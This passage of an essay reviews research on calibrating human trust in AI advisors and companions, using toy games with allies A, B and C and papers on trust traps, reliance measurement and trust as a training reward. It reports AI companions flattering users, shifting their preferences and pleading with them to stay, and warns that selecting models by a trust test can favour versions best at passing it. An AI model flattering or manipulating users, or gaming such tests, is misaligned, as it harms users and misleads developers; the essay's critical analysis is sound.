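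The paper presents an argument without an experiment, but Kirk's trial supports part of that argument. In the trial, people who spent a month with a warm chatbot became more interested in AI companionship than those with a cold one, so the chatbot had changed a preference that developers might have treated as fixed.

Trust may also keep a user's preferences from changing when they otherwise would. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap" that may explain the results of its model. An assistant that closely fits a user's preferences earns her trust, so she uses it more and it influences her more. That influence keeps her close to the preferences it learned earlier. If it also flatters her, she may not notice that it no longer suits her.

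A change of preference isn't always harmful, since friends and books also change what people want. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell legitimate change from undue influence. Anthropic's document offers one test: reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This would help if the man thought back to his first week and regretted his evenings at home, but after six months, B may also have influenced his reflections. The company could ask new users to write down what they want from a companion, then show them their answers months later, ideally after a few weeks without it.

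### Decisions without a right answer

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that trust calibration suits only some kinds of decision. It requires a known right answer, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the advice was correct. It also requires a standard that stays the same while the person uses the AI, and a decision whose options, consequences and goals are already settled.

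They give the example of a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI correctly advises that the left path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. Trusting the AI about the distance was reasonable, but it might have been better to wait, turn back or ask someone more experienced. A study of whether the hiker trusted the AI the right amount would leave out these alternatives.

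Benk and Sokol use a distinction from decision theory between small-world problems, in which people can list the possible options and outcomes, and large-world problems, in which they can't. The bridge game is a small-world problem, while the man's question to B about whether to go to a colleague's party is a large-world one. If he stays at home, he will never know how the evening would have gone, and the most useful response might be to ask what he is afraid of.

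One reply is that calibration needs better mathematics. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It divides the shortfall into the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

For example, suppose 85 of 100 disagreements with ally A happen by day, when A is always right, and 15 happen at night, when A is right only five times. An ideal player would follow A by day and her own judgment at night, and would cross safely 85 + 10 = 95 times. Real players follow A 60 times at random and cross safely 58 times. If they still followed A 60 times, but always by day, they would cross safely 60 + 10 = 70 times. Real players therefore make 25 fewer safe crossings than the ideal player because they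 rely on A too little, and another 12 fewer because they rely on it at the wrong times.

This is much more useful than the gap because it shows the developer that the main problem is players' general doubt about A. It also shows what goes wrong with ally C. If C is right only by day, players who follow it at random lose 50 of 100 crossings, all because they follow it at the wrong times.

Benk and Sokol respond that Guo and colleagues' method works only when someone has already defined the decision, because it requires knowing the value of each outcome and what an ideal decision-maker would do. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that experiments on AI advice often leave the decision poorly defined. Benk and Sokol agree, but reject the paper's suggestion that studies without a formal framework of this kind should mostly count as descriptive. They think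 this would exclude the decisions that matter most.

Their response is convincing for the party, but some of the man's other questions have right answers, such as whether he can safely take two medicines together. Even for the party, he could check part of B's reasoning, for example whether B had misremembered what his colleague said. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) similarly suggests that when results come late, managers may need to check the assumptions and evidence behind a recommendation.

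Benk and Sokol propose judging a decision by how well its structure reflects the person's goals and whether the strategy was appropriate. This is harder to measure, and they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

### From games to companionship

Wrong advice from a companion can do much more harm than wrong advice in a game, and there is no score to show whether the advice was right. The size of the loss alone can change whether someone should follow an ally. Suppose right advice gains 10 points, wrong advice loses 10, and ignoring the ally changes nothing. Following ally A, which is right 90% of the time, gains 8 points on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8). If wrong advice loses 100 points instead, following A loses 1 point on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1). Trust that is sensible in the first case would be too high in the second.

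Developers therefore can't apply figures from games directly to companions. Many students adopted a misleading advisor's answer to a reasoning question, but this doesn't show how many people would follow bad advice about a divorce. People might be more careful about a divorce because they have more to lose, or less careful because they can't see the mistakes. A design's effect may also differ between games and companions. Humanlike design did not change how much money people sent an AI in the Trust Game, but warmth made people slightly more comfortable confiding in a companion.

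The games' methods carry over better to AI companions. Researchers can assign people at random, record each person's opinion before the AI gives advice, and ask what they expect as well as what they do. The quiz players got better at choosing between their allies when they could see who had been right. Companion users rarely get such clear feedback, so they probably learn more slowly, although this is an inference from the games.

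To test the transfer directly, researchers could have people play with A or B for a month and then offer them the same AI as a companion. If people who judged its advice well in the game also judged its personal advice well, games could help predict problems with companions. But trust might also spill over from the game to the companion, so that A's skill with bridges could lead people to overtrust its advice about their marriages.

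### Reward, test or evidence for design

The most ambitious way developers can use data on trust is as a reward in training. The strongest argument for this is that users know things about their own lives that no outside test can capture. An AI that passed every test would still be of little use as a companion if nobody would confide in it.

A careful developer would not reward trust alone. In the bridge game, she could add a point when a player follows an ally's correct advice and subtract one when a player follows its wrong advice. Over 100 disagreements, A would score 54 − 6 = 48 points, B 51 − 34 = 17, and C 25 − 25 = 0. This reward favours the best ally and encourages it to win players' trust.

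However, the developer has to know which advice was right. For a companion, she might instead use people's later judgements, such as their long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to weigh more heavily after GPT-4o flattered users. These are better than instant ratings, but the relationship may still have changed the person judging.

Trust data are safer to use for exposing a bad system than for proving that an AI is good. If players follow B just as often after researchers halve its accuracy, their trust is a warning, however happy they are. Complaints can also help expose a bad system. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's remark that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". An honest reply can also get a thumbs-down, so someone should read the conversation before blaming the AI.

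A test like this works only while developers keep it separate from training. If they build 50 versions of B and release the one with the best result, they are using the test as a reward and may be choosing the version that is best at passing it.

Trust data can also provide evidence for design rules, such as telling players when an ally is unreliable or never answering a goodbye with a plea to stay. The best reason to prefer rules is that a company can publish them, other researchers can test them, and users can object to them, whereas it is hard to see what a reward model has learned. A fixed rule also doesn't keep pushing an AI to find new ways of winning trust.

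The evidence for particular rules is mixed. Raees and Papangelis examined whether design changes helped people rely on AI appropriately. Seven studies found that the changes helped, five found that they made things worse, and six found no clear effect. In Ding's study, when participants trusted the AI too much and saw only a standard warning to check the output carefully, their estimated trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases.

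Developers therefore need to test each rule with the people who will use the system. Warning players that A makes most of its mistakes at night could raise safe crossings from 58% towards 95%. But if players remember only that A makes mistakes, and follow it half as often, their safe crossings will fall to 34%.
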